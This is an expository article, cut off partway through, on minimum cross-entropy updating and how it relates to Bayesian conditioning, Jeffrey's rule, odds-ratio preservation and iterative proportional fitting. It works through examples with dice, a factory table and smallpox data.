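# Minimum cross-entropy and odds-ratio updating, and their relation to Bayesian conditioning

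## What problem does a rule for revising probabilities solve?

Minimum cross-entropy updating is a rule for changing probabilities when new information limits which probabilities a person may hold but does not settle them completely. Among the distributions that fit the information, the person adopts the one closest to the old distribution, as measured by relative entropy. Statisticians, physicists and philosophers came to the rule by different routes in the mid-twentieth century, and they still disagree about how it relates to conditioning, the standard Bayesian way of learning from evidence.

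### Probabilities, odds and likelihoods

A probability distribution assigns each of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6. The odds of a possibility are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't occur, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. Odds can also compare two possibilities out of many. For a fair die, the odds of rolling a 5 rather than a 6 are 1 to 1.

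The remaining terms are easiest to see in an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of how to measure the strength of evidence. One die is fair. Another is loaded and shows a six one third of the time. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of the two you are about to throw. Your probabilities for the four combinations are then:

| | Six | Not six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
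| Loaded die | 2/12 | 4/12 | 6/12 |
| Fair die | 1/12 | 5/12 | 6/12 |
| Total | 3/12 | 9/12 | 1 |

A partition is a set of events of which exactly one is true. "Six" and "not six" form a partition here, and so do "loaded" and "fair". The conditional probability of A given E is the share of E's probability that falls inside A, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). The probability that the die is loaded, given a six, is 2/12 divided by 3/12, or 2/3.

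A likelihood is the probability of the data assuming a hypothesis is true. For a six, the likelihoods are 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair. (They need not add up to 1, because they belong to different hypotheses.) Their ratio, 2, is called the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so if the odds on "loaded" start at 1 to 1, they become 2 to 1 after a six. Any result other than a six has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 5/6, or 4/5, so the odds would become 4 to 5 instead.

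The odds factor is the new odds divided by the old odds, and it equals the likelihood ratio when the evidence is an observed event. Alan Turing used it in wartime codebreaking in 1941 and called it "the factor". His colleague Good recalls telling him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and that Turing replied, "I suppose so".

### A theorem about one moment, a rule about two

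Bayes' theorem is the equation P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). Every term comes from the same table at the same time. Before anyone throws the die, the theorem already gives 2/3 as the conditional probability that the die is loaded given a six. It doesn't determine what you should believe once a six has come up.

The philosopher Ian Hacking stressed in 1967 that the axioms of probability constrain the beliefs a person holds at one time, but imply nothing about how beliefs at noon should relate to beliefs at one o'clock. Conditioning is a separate principle that fills this gap. Under it, a person who learns that E is true, and learns nothing else, replaces P(A) with P(A given E). When A is a hypothesis and E is data, people usually call this policy Bayes' rule, and it amounts to multiplying the odds of A by the likelihood ratio.

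The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two norms. Probabilism requires credences, or degrees of belief, to be non-negative and sum to 1. The Principle of Conditionalization requires credences in possibilities incompatible with the evidence to drop to 0, and the rest to scale up in proportion until they again sum to 1. In the die example, a six rules out the right-hand column of the table, and the remaining 2/12 and 1/12 become 2/3 and 1/3. *Conditionalization*, an entry for the Blackwell Companion to Epistemology, motivates the second norm with the idea that learning should reflect earlier suppositions. If you thought a loaded die twice as likely as a fair one on the supposition of a six, you should think so once you see a six.

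That is plausible but not proven. In the 1970s David Lewis devised a stronger argument. If someone plans to respond to E in some way other than conditioning, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer them a series of bets that each seem fair to them when offered but together guarantee a loss. Brian Skyrms defended this "dynamic Dutch book" argument, and Henry Kyburg, David Christensen and Patrick Maher criticised it. Whoever is right, conditioning needs some support beyond the probability axioms, as does every other rule for revising a distribution.

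### Evidence that does not arrive as an event

Conditioning also needs an event E that the person now takes to be certain and to which the old distribution had already given a probability. *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) describes two ways this can fail.

One problem for a rule that revises probabilities is called the problem of probable knowledge. A radio station is about to play a recording of Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You give each a probability of 1/2. When the recording starts, the voice sounds like Olivier's, though you would not swear to it, and your probability for Olivier rises to perhaps 0.8. It is hard to say what you have learned for certain. You still don't know that the reader is Olivier. You could say you learned that "the voice sounded like that", but you had no prior probability for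 hearing exactly that sound, and you may be unable to describe it even afterwards. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought such cases were the norm, and that observation rarely or never raises a proposition's probability directly to 1.

Jeffrey's rule covers the case. It takes a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, along with new probabilities Q(E₁), …, Q(Eₙ) for its cells, and sets the probability of any other event A to

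Q(A) = P(A given E₁) Q(E₁) + … + P(A given Eₙ) Q(Eₙ).

The old probabilities within each cell stay in proportion, and only the weights of the cells change. Suppose your probability that the recording was made before 1950 was 0.6 if the reader was Olivier and 0.3 if it was Gielgud. Your prior for an early recording was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Hearing the voice changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so the new probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

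The calculation is valid only if the sound changed your mind about the reader and nothing else. Diaconis and Zabell point out that it might well have changed your mind about other things, since crackle and hiss carry information about a recording's age. If you heard crackle, the figures 0.6 and 0.3 no longer apply and 0.54 is wrong. The judgement that the conditional probabilities have not changed is called rigidity, and Jeffrey's rule is equivalent to it. The figure 0.8 is an input to the rule, which can't be used to judge whether 0.8 was a sensible reaction to the voice.

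If one cell's new probability is 1, the other terms are zero and Jeffrey's rule reduces to conditioning. Recent work such as *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026), a paper on beliefs about quantum systems, describes this as the relation between "soft" and "hard" evidence.

The other failure comes from unanticipated knowledge. In Diaconis and Zabell's example, a person assigns a probability to each of the eight possible sequences of success and failure in three coming trials of a new surgical procedure. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The news is relevant, but it is not an event in the eight-point space. The symmetry of the problem supplies a partition of the sequences by number of successes. The report contains no information about the order of results, so someone who considered all orderings of a given number of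 successes equally likely can continue to do so, and needs to reassess only the probability of each number of successes. If the new probability of exactly two successes is 0.384, each of the three sequences with two successes gets 0.128.

A reported average is harder to handle. Suppose you believe a die is fair, so your expected value for the next throw is 3.5. Someone you trust has thrown it many thousands of times and reports an average of 4.5, and you conclude that your expected value should now be 4.5. No set of faces corresponds to that report, so you have nothing among the six outcomes to condition on. You cannot apply Jeffrey's rule either, because the report does not give a new probability for any face or group of faces. It gives only a constraint, which is that your posterior must have an expected value of 4.5. Many posteriors satisfy it, including one that puts probability 1/2 on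 each of faces 4 and 5, and one that puts 0.3 on face 1 and 0.7 on face 6. Both look absurd as responses to the report, since each rules out four faces for no reason that the report contains.

You could have prepared for this by assigning each possible report a prior probability under every hypothesis about the die, and then conditioning on the report you received, but few people have such probabilities.

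### Relative entropy and the rule

To say why those two posteriors are absurd, one needs a measure of how far a new distribution Q has moved from an old one P. Relative entropy is

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)],

with the sum running over all the possibilities x. Each term takes the factor by which the probability of x has changed, turns it into a logarithm, and weights it by the new probability. A possibility with Q(x) = 0 contributes nothing. The logarithms here are natural ones; another base would change the unit and leave every comparison as it was.

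Good's dice give a two-outcome case. Let P be the fair die's distribution over "six" and "not six", which is (1/6, 5/6), and let Q be the loaded die's, which is (1/3, 2/3). The probability of a six has doubled and the probability of anything else has shrunk by a factor of 4/5, so

D(Q||P) = (1/3) log 2 + (2/3) log (4/5) ≈ 0.231 − 0.149 = 0.082.

In the other direction, D(P||Q) is about 0.070. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. Like a distance, it is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same.

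The factors 2 and 4/5 are also the likelihood ratios for "loaded" against "fair". Good calls the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and the weights of independent observations add. So 0.082 is the average weight of evidence from one throw of the loaded die that it is loaded. Turing pointed out to Good in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth cannot be negative, which is the same inequality as D(Q||P) ≥ 0.

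Minimum cross-entropy updating can now be stated exactly. Given a prior P and a constraint, adopt the permitted Q for which D(Q||P) is smallest.

For the die with the reported average, the distribution split evenly between faces 4 and 5 has a relative entropy of about 1.10 from the fair die, and the distribution on faces 1 and 6 has one of about 1.18. The minimum for that average is about 0.18. The distribution that attains it gives every face a positive probability, rising from face 1 to face 6 (roughly 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347).

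### Two meanings of "cross-entropy"

The name of the rule is a trap for a modern reader. In current usage the cross-entropy of Q and P is −Σ Q(x) log P(x), which is a different quantity from relative entropy. The two differ by the entropy of Q, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is:

D(Q||P) = −Σ Q(x) log P(x) − H(Q), where H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x).

Minimising cross-entropy in the current sense would be a terrible way to revise beliefs, because it would make a person certain of the likeliest outcome even if they had received no information. Suppose the prior P gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The values of −log P are about 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, and the cross-entropy is their average, weighted by the revised distribution Q. This average is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the first outcome, which raises that outcome's probability from 0.5 to 1. Minimising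 relative entropy with no constraint leaves the prior unchanged, because relative entropy subtracts the entropy H(Q) from the cross-entropy, and H(Q) is larger for distributions that are more spread out.

The two minimisations are easy to confuse because they agree in a very common application. A statistician who fits a model to data holds the first distribution fixed at the observed frequencies and varies the second, so the entropy of the first is constant and does not affect where the minimum lies. In updating, the first distribution varies, so its entropy can affect where the minimum lies.

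The older name is still used. Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, use "minimum cross-entropy principle" for minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) subject to constraints. They also find some lingering confusion in the literature about the scope of entropy methods, and point out that the divergence is asymmetric. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* gives other names for the divergence, including "information for discrimination", "I-divergence" and "directed divergence".

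### Where the rule came from

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced relative entropy to statistics in 1951 as a measure of how well data can discriminate between two populations, not as a rule for revising probabilities. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that probabilities based on partial information, such as the average energy of a gas, should be assigned by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the information. He regarded this distribution as the least committed about whatever the information leaves open, and used the principle to recover the standard formulas of statistical mechanics. Kullback's 1959 book, *Information Theory and Statistics*, developed the corresponding principle for relative entropy, which, unlike Jaynes's, begins with a given distribution.

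Good (1963), in *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables*, treated maximum entropy and some generalisations of it as a heuristic for generating null hypotheses for a statistician to test, rather than as a rule of belief. Proposing a hypothesis for testing commits the statistician to much less than adopting a posterior to believe and bet on. The main application was to tables of counts. If you know only the row and column totals of a two-way table, maximum entropy leads to the hypothesis that rows and columns are independent. For a two-by-two table with cells a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom, independence means that the table odds ratio ad/bc equals 1. (In the table of dice above it is 2 × 5 divided by 4 × 1, or 2.5, because loaded dice are more likely to show a six.)

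The stronger reading took hold in 1980, when P. M. Williams argued that conditioning is a special case of minimising relative entropy. This would make the rule a generalisation of Bayesian practice rather than a rival to it. In the same year, John Shore and Rodney Johnson published an axiomatic derivation of the rule, which their title calls "minimum cross-entropy". They aimed to show that any method of updating on constraints must give the same answers as the rule if it meets certain consistency requirements.

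### Why the rule needs a prior

On a finite set, Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is the same as Kullback's principle of minimum cross-entropy with a uniform prior. If P is uniform over n possibilities, then D(Q||P) = log n − H(Q), so the Q with the greatest entropy also has the least relative entropy from P. For the die, log 6 is about 1.79 and the entropy of the chosen posterior is about 1.61, so the difference is the relative entropy of 0.18 found earlier. Both principles therefore revise a prior, although readers often take them for ways of producing probabilities out of ignorance.

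Minimising relative entropy gives no reason to choose a uniform prior. The prior P is an input to the rule, just as it is to conditioning, and different priors can lead to different results from the same information. Suppose two people learn that the first of three outcomes is impossible. One began with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The other began with a third on each outcome and ends with 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Both have followed the rule correctly, so if either ends up with foolish beliefs, the problem is in that person's prior.

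If the prior gives an outcome x zero probability, any posterior Q with Q(x) > 0 has infinite relative entropy to the prior. The rule therefore keeps x at zero as long as some permitted posterior has finite relative entropy. If the new information requires x to have positive probability, every permitted posterior has infinite relative entropy and the rule gives no answer. Conditioning on E similarly fails when P(E) = 0, because its formula divides by P(E).

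## How is the new distribution found, and what happens to the odds?

The reported average for the die is a very common kind of constraint. Each possibility x has a number f(x), such as the number of spots on a face, and the average of f(x) under the posterior must equal a given value, m. The posterior is the Q with the smallest D(Q||P) among all distributions for which Σ Q(x) f(x) = m.

### Solving for a constraint on an average

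Suppose Q is the minimum, and move a tiny amount of probability from one possibility, y, to another, x. Per unit of probability moved, the average of f changes by f(x) − f(y), and the relative entropy changes by log [Q(x)/P(x)] − log [Q(y)/P(y)], which is the logarithm of the odds factor between x and y.

One such move usually breaks the constraint, but a second move between two other possibilities can bring the average back to m. If raising the average cost less relative entropy with one pair than with another, you could raise it with the cheap pair, lower it with the expensive pair, and end up with a smaller relative entropy than you started with. Q would then not be the minimum. The cost per unit of average must therefore be the same for every pair. If k stands for this common cost, then

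log (odds factor between x and y) = k [f(x) − f(y)].

The textbook derivation reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a device for folding constraints into the quantity to be minimised. You subtract k times the constraint on the average, and c times the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1:

Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)] − k [Σ Q(x) f(x) − m] − c [Σ Q(x) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to each Q(x) to zero gives

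log [Q(x)/P(x)] + 1 − k f(x) − c = 0,

and solving for Q(x) gives

Q(x) = P(x) exp(k f(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) exp(k f(x)).

You multiply each prior probability by exp(k f(x)), then divide by Z so that the results sum to 1. If the information fixes several averages, the exponent becomes k₁f₁(x) + k₂f₂(x) + …, with one term for each average.

The last step is to find the k that makes the average of f under Q equal m. When k is 0, Q is the same as P. As k rises, probability shifts towards possibilities with higher f, and the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of f under Q, which is positive unless f is constant. On a finite set, the average approaches the largest available value of f as k goes to infinity and the smallest as k goes to minus infinity. So for any m strictly between those two values, exactly one k works.

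Z cancels when you divide the formula for one possibility by the formula for another:

Q(x)/Q(y) = [P(x)/P(y)] × exp(k [f(x) − f(y)]).

Two possibilities with the same f keep the odds they had. For example, a game with a fair die pays nothing for a 1, 2 or 3, one pound for a 4 or 5, and two pounds for a 6. Your expected payout is about 67 pence, and then you learn that it should be one pound. The solution has exp(k) = √3, or about 1.73. Faces 1, 2 and 3 each get a probability of 0.106, faces 4 and 5 each get 0.183, and face 6 gets 0.317. The odds of a 4 against a 1 have grown by a factor of 1.73, and those of a 6 against a 1 by a factor of 3. If you had started out thinking a 1 twice as likely as a 2, you would still think so, because both have the same payout.

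### The die with an average of 4.5

Williams's 1980 paper includes the example of a die whose average roll is required to be 4.5. Here f(x) is the number of spots, which rises by 1 from each face to the next, so the update multiplies the odds of each face against the face with one fewer spot by the same factor, r = exp(k). The prior is uniform, so the posterior probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are proportional to 1, r, r², r³, r⁴ and r⁵.

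A little trial and error finds r. With r = 1.4 the average is 4.42, and with r = 1.5 it is 4.58. The exact value is about 1.449, so k is about 0.371, and dividing by the sum of the six terms gives the posterior quoted earlier:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Posterior | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

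The odds of a 6 against a 1 were even and are now about 6.4 to 1. A posterior that gives some face zero probability can't minimize the relative entropy, because log [Q(x)/P(x)] goes to minus infinity as Q(x) goes to zero, so giving that face a small probability would lower the relative entropy at an unlimited rate. This rules out the posterior that splits all the probability between faces 4 and 5.

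The multiplier k is also the rate at which the minimum relative entropy changes as the required average changes. Here k is about 0.371, so raising the required average from 4.5 to 4.51 would raise the minimum relative entropy by about 0.01 × 0.371, or 0.0037.

Setting derivatives to zero finds a flat point, which need not be a minimum. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, avoided Lagrange multipliers altogether and relied on a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem, in which relative entropy plays the role of squared distance. If Q has the exponential form and meets the constraint, then every other permitted distribution R with finite relative entropy from the prior satisfies

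D(R||P) = D(R||Q) + D(Q||P).

For any distribution R under which f has an average of m, the difference D(R||P) − D(R||Q) equals Σ R(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)], which is Σ R(x) [k f(x) − log Z], or km − log Z. This value is the same for every such R, and when R is Q it equals D(Q||P). Therefore D(R||P) = D(Q||P) + D(R||Q). Because D(R||Q) is positive unless R and Q are the same, Q is closer to the prior than any other permitted distribution.

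You can check this on the die. The distribution split between faces 4 and 5 has a relative entropy of 1.099 from the prior and 0.920 from the posterior. The posterior's relative entropy from the prior is 0.178, and 0.920 + 0.178 equals 1.099, apart from rounding.

### Fixing the margins of a table

Information is often about the totals of a table rather than its cells. Suppose you are about to meet a randomly chosen factory employee, and your probabilities are as follows.

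| Prior | Drives | Takes the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Day shift | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The odds of driving are 4 to 1 on the night shift and 2 to 3 on the day shift. The table's odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 6.

You then learn that half the staff work nights, as you thought, but that only 40% of staff drive. This fixes the row and column totals (the table's margins) but not the individual cells. Diaconis and Zabell, in *Updating Subjective Probability*, study this kind of problem as revising two partitions at once, here the shifts and the means of transport.

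In a two-by-two table with fixed margins, you can only make one kind of change. If you add a little probability to the top-left cell, you must take the same amount from the top-right cell to preserve the row total and from the bottom-left cell to preserve the column total, and then add it to the bottom-right cell. Let the prior cells be a, b, c and d, and the posterior cells a′, b′, c′ and d′. At the minimum this change has no first-order effect on the relative entropy, so

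log (a′/a) − log (b′/b) − log (c′/c) + log (d′/d) = 0.

Rearranging gives a′d′/(b′c′) = ad/(bc), so the update leaves the table's odds ratio unchanged. Naszodi (2023) gives essentially this proof in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*.

That is enough to solve the example. If t is the new probability that an employee works nights and drives, the other cells are 0.5 − t, 0.4 − t and 0.1 + t. Setting the odds ratio to 6 gives t(0.1 + t) = 6(0.5 − t)(0.4 − t), whose solutions are 0.3 and 0.8. Only 40% of staff drive, so t must be 0.3.

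| Posterior | Drives | Takes the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Day shift | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The odds of driving are now 3 to 2 at night and 1 to 4 by day, so their ratio is still 6. The relative entropy from the prior is 0.098. Treating shift and transport as independent, with the same totals, would have given 0.191 and removed the association between them, even though the news was no reason to doubt it.

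This is the exponential solution again. Each row or column total is the average of a quantity that equals 1 in that row or column and 0 elsewhere, so the formula multiplies each cell by one factor for its row and another for its column. In the example, factors of 1.5 for the night shift, 1 for the day shift, 0.5 for drivers and 4/3 for bus passengers turn the prior into the posterior. The products ad and bc are each multiplied by both row factors and both column factors, so their ratio doesn't change. For the same reason, in a table of any size with positive cells, every block formed by two rows and two columns keeps its odds ratio.

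### Iterative proportional fitting

The quadratic equation works only for two-by-two tables. For larger ones, statisticians use iterative proportional fitting, which economists often call RAS. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, traces it to a 1940 proposal by W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan for estimating the cells of a table with known totals. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand:

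1. Multiply each row by whatever number gives it the required total.
2. Multiply each column by whatever number gives it the required total. This usually upsets the rows.
3. Repeat both steps until all the totals are as close as you want.

The row totals in the factory table are already correct, so the first change is to the columns. The drivers' total must fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so you multiply both cells in their column by 2/3. The bus passengers' total must rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so you multiply both cells in theirs by 3/2.

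| After | Night, drives | Night, bus | Day, drives | Day, bus | A total still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | drivers 0.600 |
| Columns | 0.267 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.450 | night 0.417 |
| Rows | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.114 | 0.386 | drivers 0.434 |
| Columns | 0.295 | 0.191 | 0.105 | 0.409 | night 0.486 |
| Rows | 0.303 | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.398 | drivers 0.406 |
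| Columns | 0.299 | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.402 | night 0.498 |

The odds ratio is 6 in every line, apart from rounding, because scaling a row or a column multiplies ad and bc by the same number.

The first column step multiplies the odds of driving in both shifts by 4/9, or 0.444, which is also the factor that takes the overall odds from 3:2 to 2:3. But once the shifts are restored to half each, drivers make up 43.4% of staff instead of the required 40%. The correct factor within each shift is 0.375. An odds factor that applies to every subgroup generally differs from the factor for the whole population, even if the subgroup sizes stay the same.

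Each scaling step is itself a minimum cross-entropy update, for the rows alone or the columns alone. Csiszar used this fact to prove that, on a finite set, the procedure converges even if the prior contains zeros, provided that some permitted distribution has finite relative entropy from the prior. The Pythagorean identity applies at each step, so the relative entropies of all the steps add up to at most the relative entropy of the final posterior from the prior, and the steps must shrink towards zero. In the factory example, the first column step accounts for 0.081 of the total 0.098, leaving 0.017 for all the other steps. The same proof covers constraints on averages other than row and column totals. A later section on the order of evidence discusses what follows if a person stops after one pass.

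### What "odds-ratio updating" can mean

Statisticians have usually called this rule the minimum discrimination information principle, and Csiszar calls the posterior the I-projection of the prior. "Odds-ratio updating" is not a standard name, but it describes two different properties of the rule, which are easy to confuse.

The rule multiplies the odds of any possibility x against another, y, by exp(k [f(x) − f(y)]), much as observing an event multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is similar, but the factors are found differently. A likelihood ratio is calculated from probabilities that a person had already assigned to the evidence, whereas k is chosen to give the new distribution the required average, which doesn't require anyone to have assigned a probability to the report.

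In the other sense, the rule preserves the table odds ratio, which compares two sets of odds held at the same time. Both senses apply to the factory example, where the odds of driving fell to 0.375 times their earlier value in each shift and the ratio between the two shifts' odds stayed at 6.

Every solution with the exponential form multiplies odds, but preserving the table's odds ratio depends on the information being about margins alone. If you had also learned that 70% of night workers drive, the cells would have to be 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.45, and the ratio would rise to 21.

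### Other measures of association

The rule preserves the odds ratio, but it doesn't generally preserve other measures of how strongly rows and columns go together. In the factory example, night workers were twice as likely as day workers to drive before the update (0.8 against 0.4) and three times as likely after it (0.6 against 0.2). The correlation is unchanged in this example only because the posterior is the prior with its rows and columns both swapped.

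A table of smallpox cases from Sheffield is more typical. Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo use it in *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* to show how lopsided totals can obscure an association. Of the 552 unvaccinated patients, 274 did not recover, compared with 200 of the 4,151 vaccinated patients. The odds ratio is 19.47. If you keep that odds ratio but change the totals so that half the patients are vaccinated and half recover, the proportions become about 0.408 each for vaccinated patients who recovered and unvaccinated patients who did not, and 0.092 for each of the other two groups. The correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.63, which suggests a stronger association, but the relative risk of not recovering without vaccination falls from about 10.3 to 4.4, which suggests a weaker one.

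Even odds ratios can change if you ignore one of the variables. Fontana and colleagues give a table of three yes-or-no variables in which fitting the totals preserves the odds ratio between the first two at each value of the third. But if you sum the table over the third variable, the odds ratio between the first two falls from 0.40 to about 0.36, because the third variable's totals have changed and its two values now have different weights in the sum.

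Naszodi argues that for some purposes the odds ratio is the wrong thing to hold fixed, using the example of marriage between people with different levels of education. To find out whether a younger generation is choosier than an older one, researchers construct the table of couples that would have arisen if education levels had changed but preferences had not. If they use iterative proportional fitting, they equate unchanged preferences with unchanged odds ratios. Naszodi prefers a method developed with a co-author, which instead preserves where the number of highly educated couples falls between its value under independence and the largest value the totals allow. In US census data from 1980 to 2010, proportional fitting implies that social cohesion between education groups fell steadily, while the alternative implies that it rose and then fell. Naszodi reports that surveys of marital preferences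 agree with the second pattern.

On the Sheffield table, the alternative would put about 0.381 in the first cell rather than 0.408, so the choice matters. The dispute is about predicting one population from another, so it doesn't show that relative entropy is a bad guide for revising a single set of beliefs. But it does show that keeping the odds ratio is a substantive assumption. In the factory, that assumption is sensible if you think the drop in driving affected both shifts through a common cause, such as the price of fuel, but not if you know that the company closed the car park at night.

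Naszodi's further claim that proportional fitting gives the same table as maximum likelihood is wrong for a random sample from a population with known totals. Maximum likelihood chooses the probabilities under which the sample was most likely. This minimises the relative entropy with the sample first and the fitted table second, which is the reverse of the order in proportional fitting. If the factory prior were a set of sample frequencies, maximum likelihood would put about 0.284 in the first cell and lower the odds ratio to about 4.4.

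### When some cells are zero

A cell that starts at zero stays at zero, which makes the odds ratio uninformative. If a is zero and b and c are not, ad/(bc) is zero whatever d is, and if b is zero the ratio is undefined.

A zero in the prior can also force another cell to zero. Suppose that every unvaccinated patient in Sheffield had recovered, and you again require all the totals to be one half. Unvaccinated patients who recovered must then have a probability of one half, because theirs is the only nonzero cell in its row. That is also the full total for patients who recovered, so the probability for vaccinated patients who recovered, by far the largest group in the original table, must be zero. Iterative proportional fitting drives that cell towards zero without ever reaching it. The limit is still the permitted distribution closest to the prior, but it excludes something that the prior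 treated as likely. If the totals were instead one third for unvaccinated patients and two thirds for patients who recovered, all three remaining cells could stay positive.

Csiszar gives the general condition for two-way tables. Row and column factors that produce the required totals exist if and only if some table with those totals has zeros in exactly the same places as the prior. In 2025, Fontana and colleagues showed how to check the corresponding condition for yes-or-no tables in any number of dimensions when all the totals are one half. Their quickest method uses linear programming to look for a table in which every permitted cell is above zero, and it handles 12 variables (4,096 cells) in under a second.

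Even if a suitable table exists, the ordinary odds ratios may not be enough to identify it. In a three-by-three table with zeros down the diagonal, such as a record of who beat whom among three players, every two-by-two block contains a zero, so none of the usual odds ratios is usable. Proportional fitting multiplies each cell by a row factor and a column factor. It therefore still preserves the product of cells (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1) divided by the product of cells (1,3), (2,1) and (3,2), because each product contains every row factor and every column factor once. In general, fitting preserves any ratio of cell products in which these factors cancel, and the odds ratio is the simplest example.

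### When the rule has exactly one answer

Csiszar proved that a closest permitted distribution exists if the constraint is convex and closed and permits at least one distribution with finite relative entropy from the prior. A constraint is convex if any mixture of two permitted posteriors is also permitted. It is closed if the limit of any convergent sequence of permitted posteriors is also permitted.

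Convexity also guarantees that only one permitted distribution minimizes relative entropy. Relative entropy is strictly convex in Q, meaning the halfway mixture of two different distributions has a lower relative entropy from the prior than the average of their two values. If two permitted distributions tied for the minimum, their mixture would also be permitted and would have a lower relative entropy than either.

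When there are finitely many outcomes, the distributions with specified averages always form a closed, convex set. The rule can then fail only if the constraint conflicts with the prior's zeros or if no posterior can meet it, as when someone reports that a die averages 6.5. An average of exactly 6 is a borderline case. The rule selects the only permitted posterior, which assigns probability 1 to a 6 and has a relative entropy of log 6, or 1.79, but no finite k produces this posterior.

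Williams accepted that the rule fails for some other constraints. Suppose you learn only that the die's average is greater than 4.5. For any posterior that satisfies this constraint, another with an average slightly nearer 4.5 is closer to the prior, so there is no closest one. The natural fix is to read the report as "at least 4.5", which makes the constraint closed and gives the same answer as an average of exactly 4.5.

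A report that the average is either 2.5 or 4.5 is not convex, because an even mixture of the two has an average of 3.5. Two mirror-image posteriors tie for the minimum cross-entropy, at 0.178. In a worse example, you believe that two coins always land the same way, with probability 1/2 for two heads and 1/2 for two tails, and then learn that the coins are independent. The only independent distributions that give zero probability to the outcomes your prior rules out are certainty of two heads and certainty of two tails. They tie at log 2, and neither is reasonable to believe.

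On an infinite set, there may be no distribution that minimizes relative entropy, even when the only constraint is on the average. Let the prior probability of each positive whole number n be proportional to 1/n³, which gives an average of about 1.37, and suppose that the average must be 5. The exponential formula fails because exp(kn)/n³ grows without limit for any positive k, and a negative k lowers the average. You can instead raise the average to 5 by moving a tiny amount of probability to a very large number, which barely changes the other probabilities. Moving an even smaller amount to an even larger number does the same with less relative entropy. The relative entropy can get as close to zero as you like but never reach it, because only the prior has a relative entropy of zero, and its average isn't 5.

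## Why does the answer not depend on the choice of coordinates?

Unlike the roll of a die, a length or temperature can take a continuous range of values, and people can describe it in more than one way. For example, you can record the size of a square by its side or its area, since each determines the other. Switching between them shouldn't change what you believe after an update. Minimum cross-entropy updating meets this requirement, but maximising plain entropy does not.

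### Sides and areas

A continuous quantity x has a probability density p(x), and the probability of a very short interval around x is p(x) times the interval's width. The obvious counterpart of entropy is the differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Among densities on an interval of fixed length, the uniform density has the largest differential entropy.

Suppose all you know about a square is that its side is between 1 and 2 centimetres. Maximising entropy over sides gives a uniform density, so the probability that the side is at most 1.5 is 0.5. Maximising entropy over areas, which run from 1 to 4 square centimetres, gives a uniform density over areas instead. The side is at most 1.5 exactly when the area is at most 2.25, which now has probability 1.25/3, or about 0.417. The same event therefore gets two different probabilities from the same information.

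The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a starker version, adapted from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether you spread probability evenly over length, face area or volume.

The value of a density at a point depends on the variable you use. When a square has side s, its area grows by about 2s times any small increase in the side. A short interval of sides near 2 therefore covers about twice as much area as an equally short one near 1, so the same probability is spread more thinly over the area. A density that is uniform in the side becomes 1/(2√a) over the area a, which falls from 0.5 for the smallest square to 0.25 for the largest. *Hamiltonian mechanics is conservation of information entropy* (2020) compares this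 to a change of units, which turns 1 kilogram per metre into 1,000 kilograms per kilometre.

Differential entropy inherits the problem. If u is a new coordinate, then

entropy in u = entropy in x + average of log |du/dx|.

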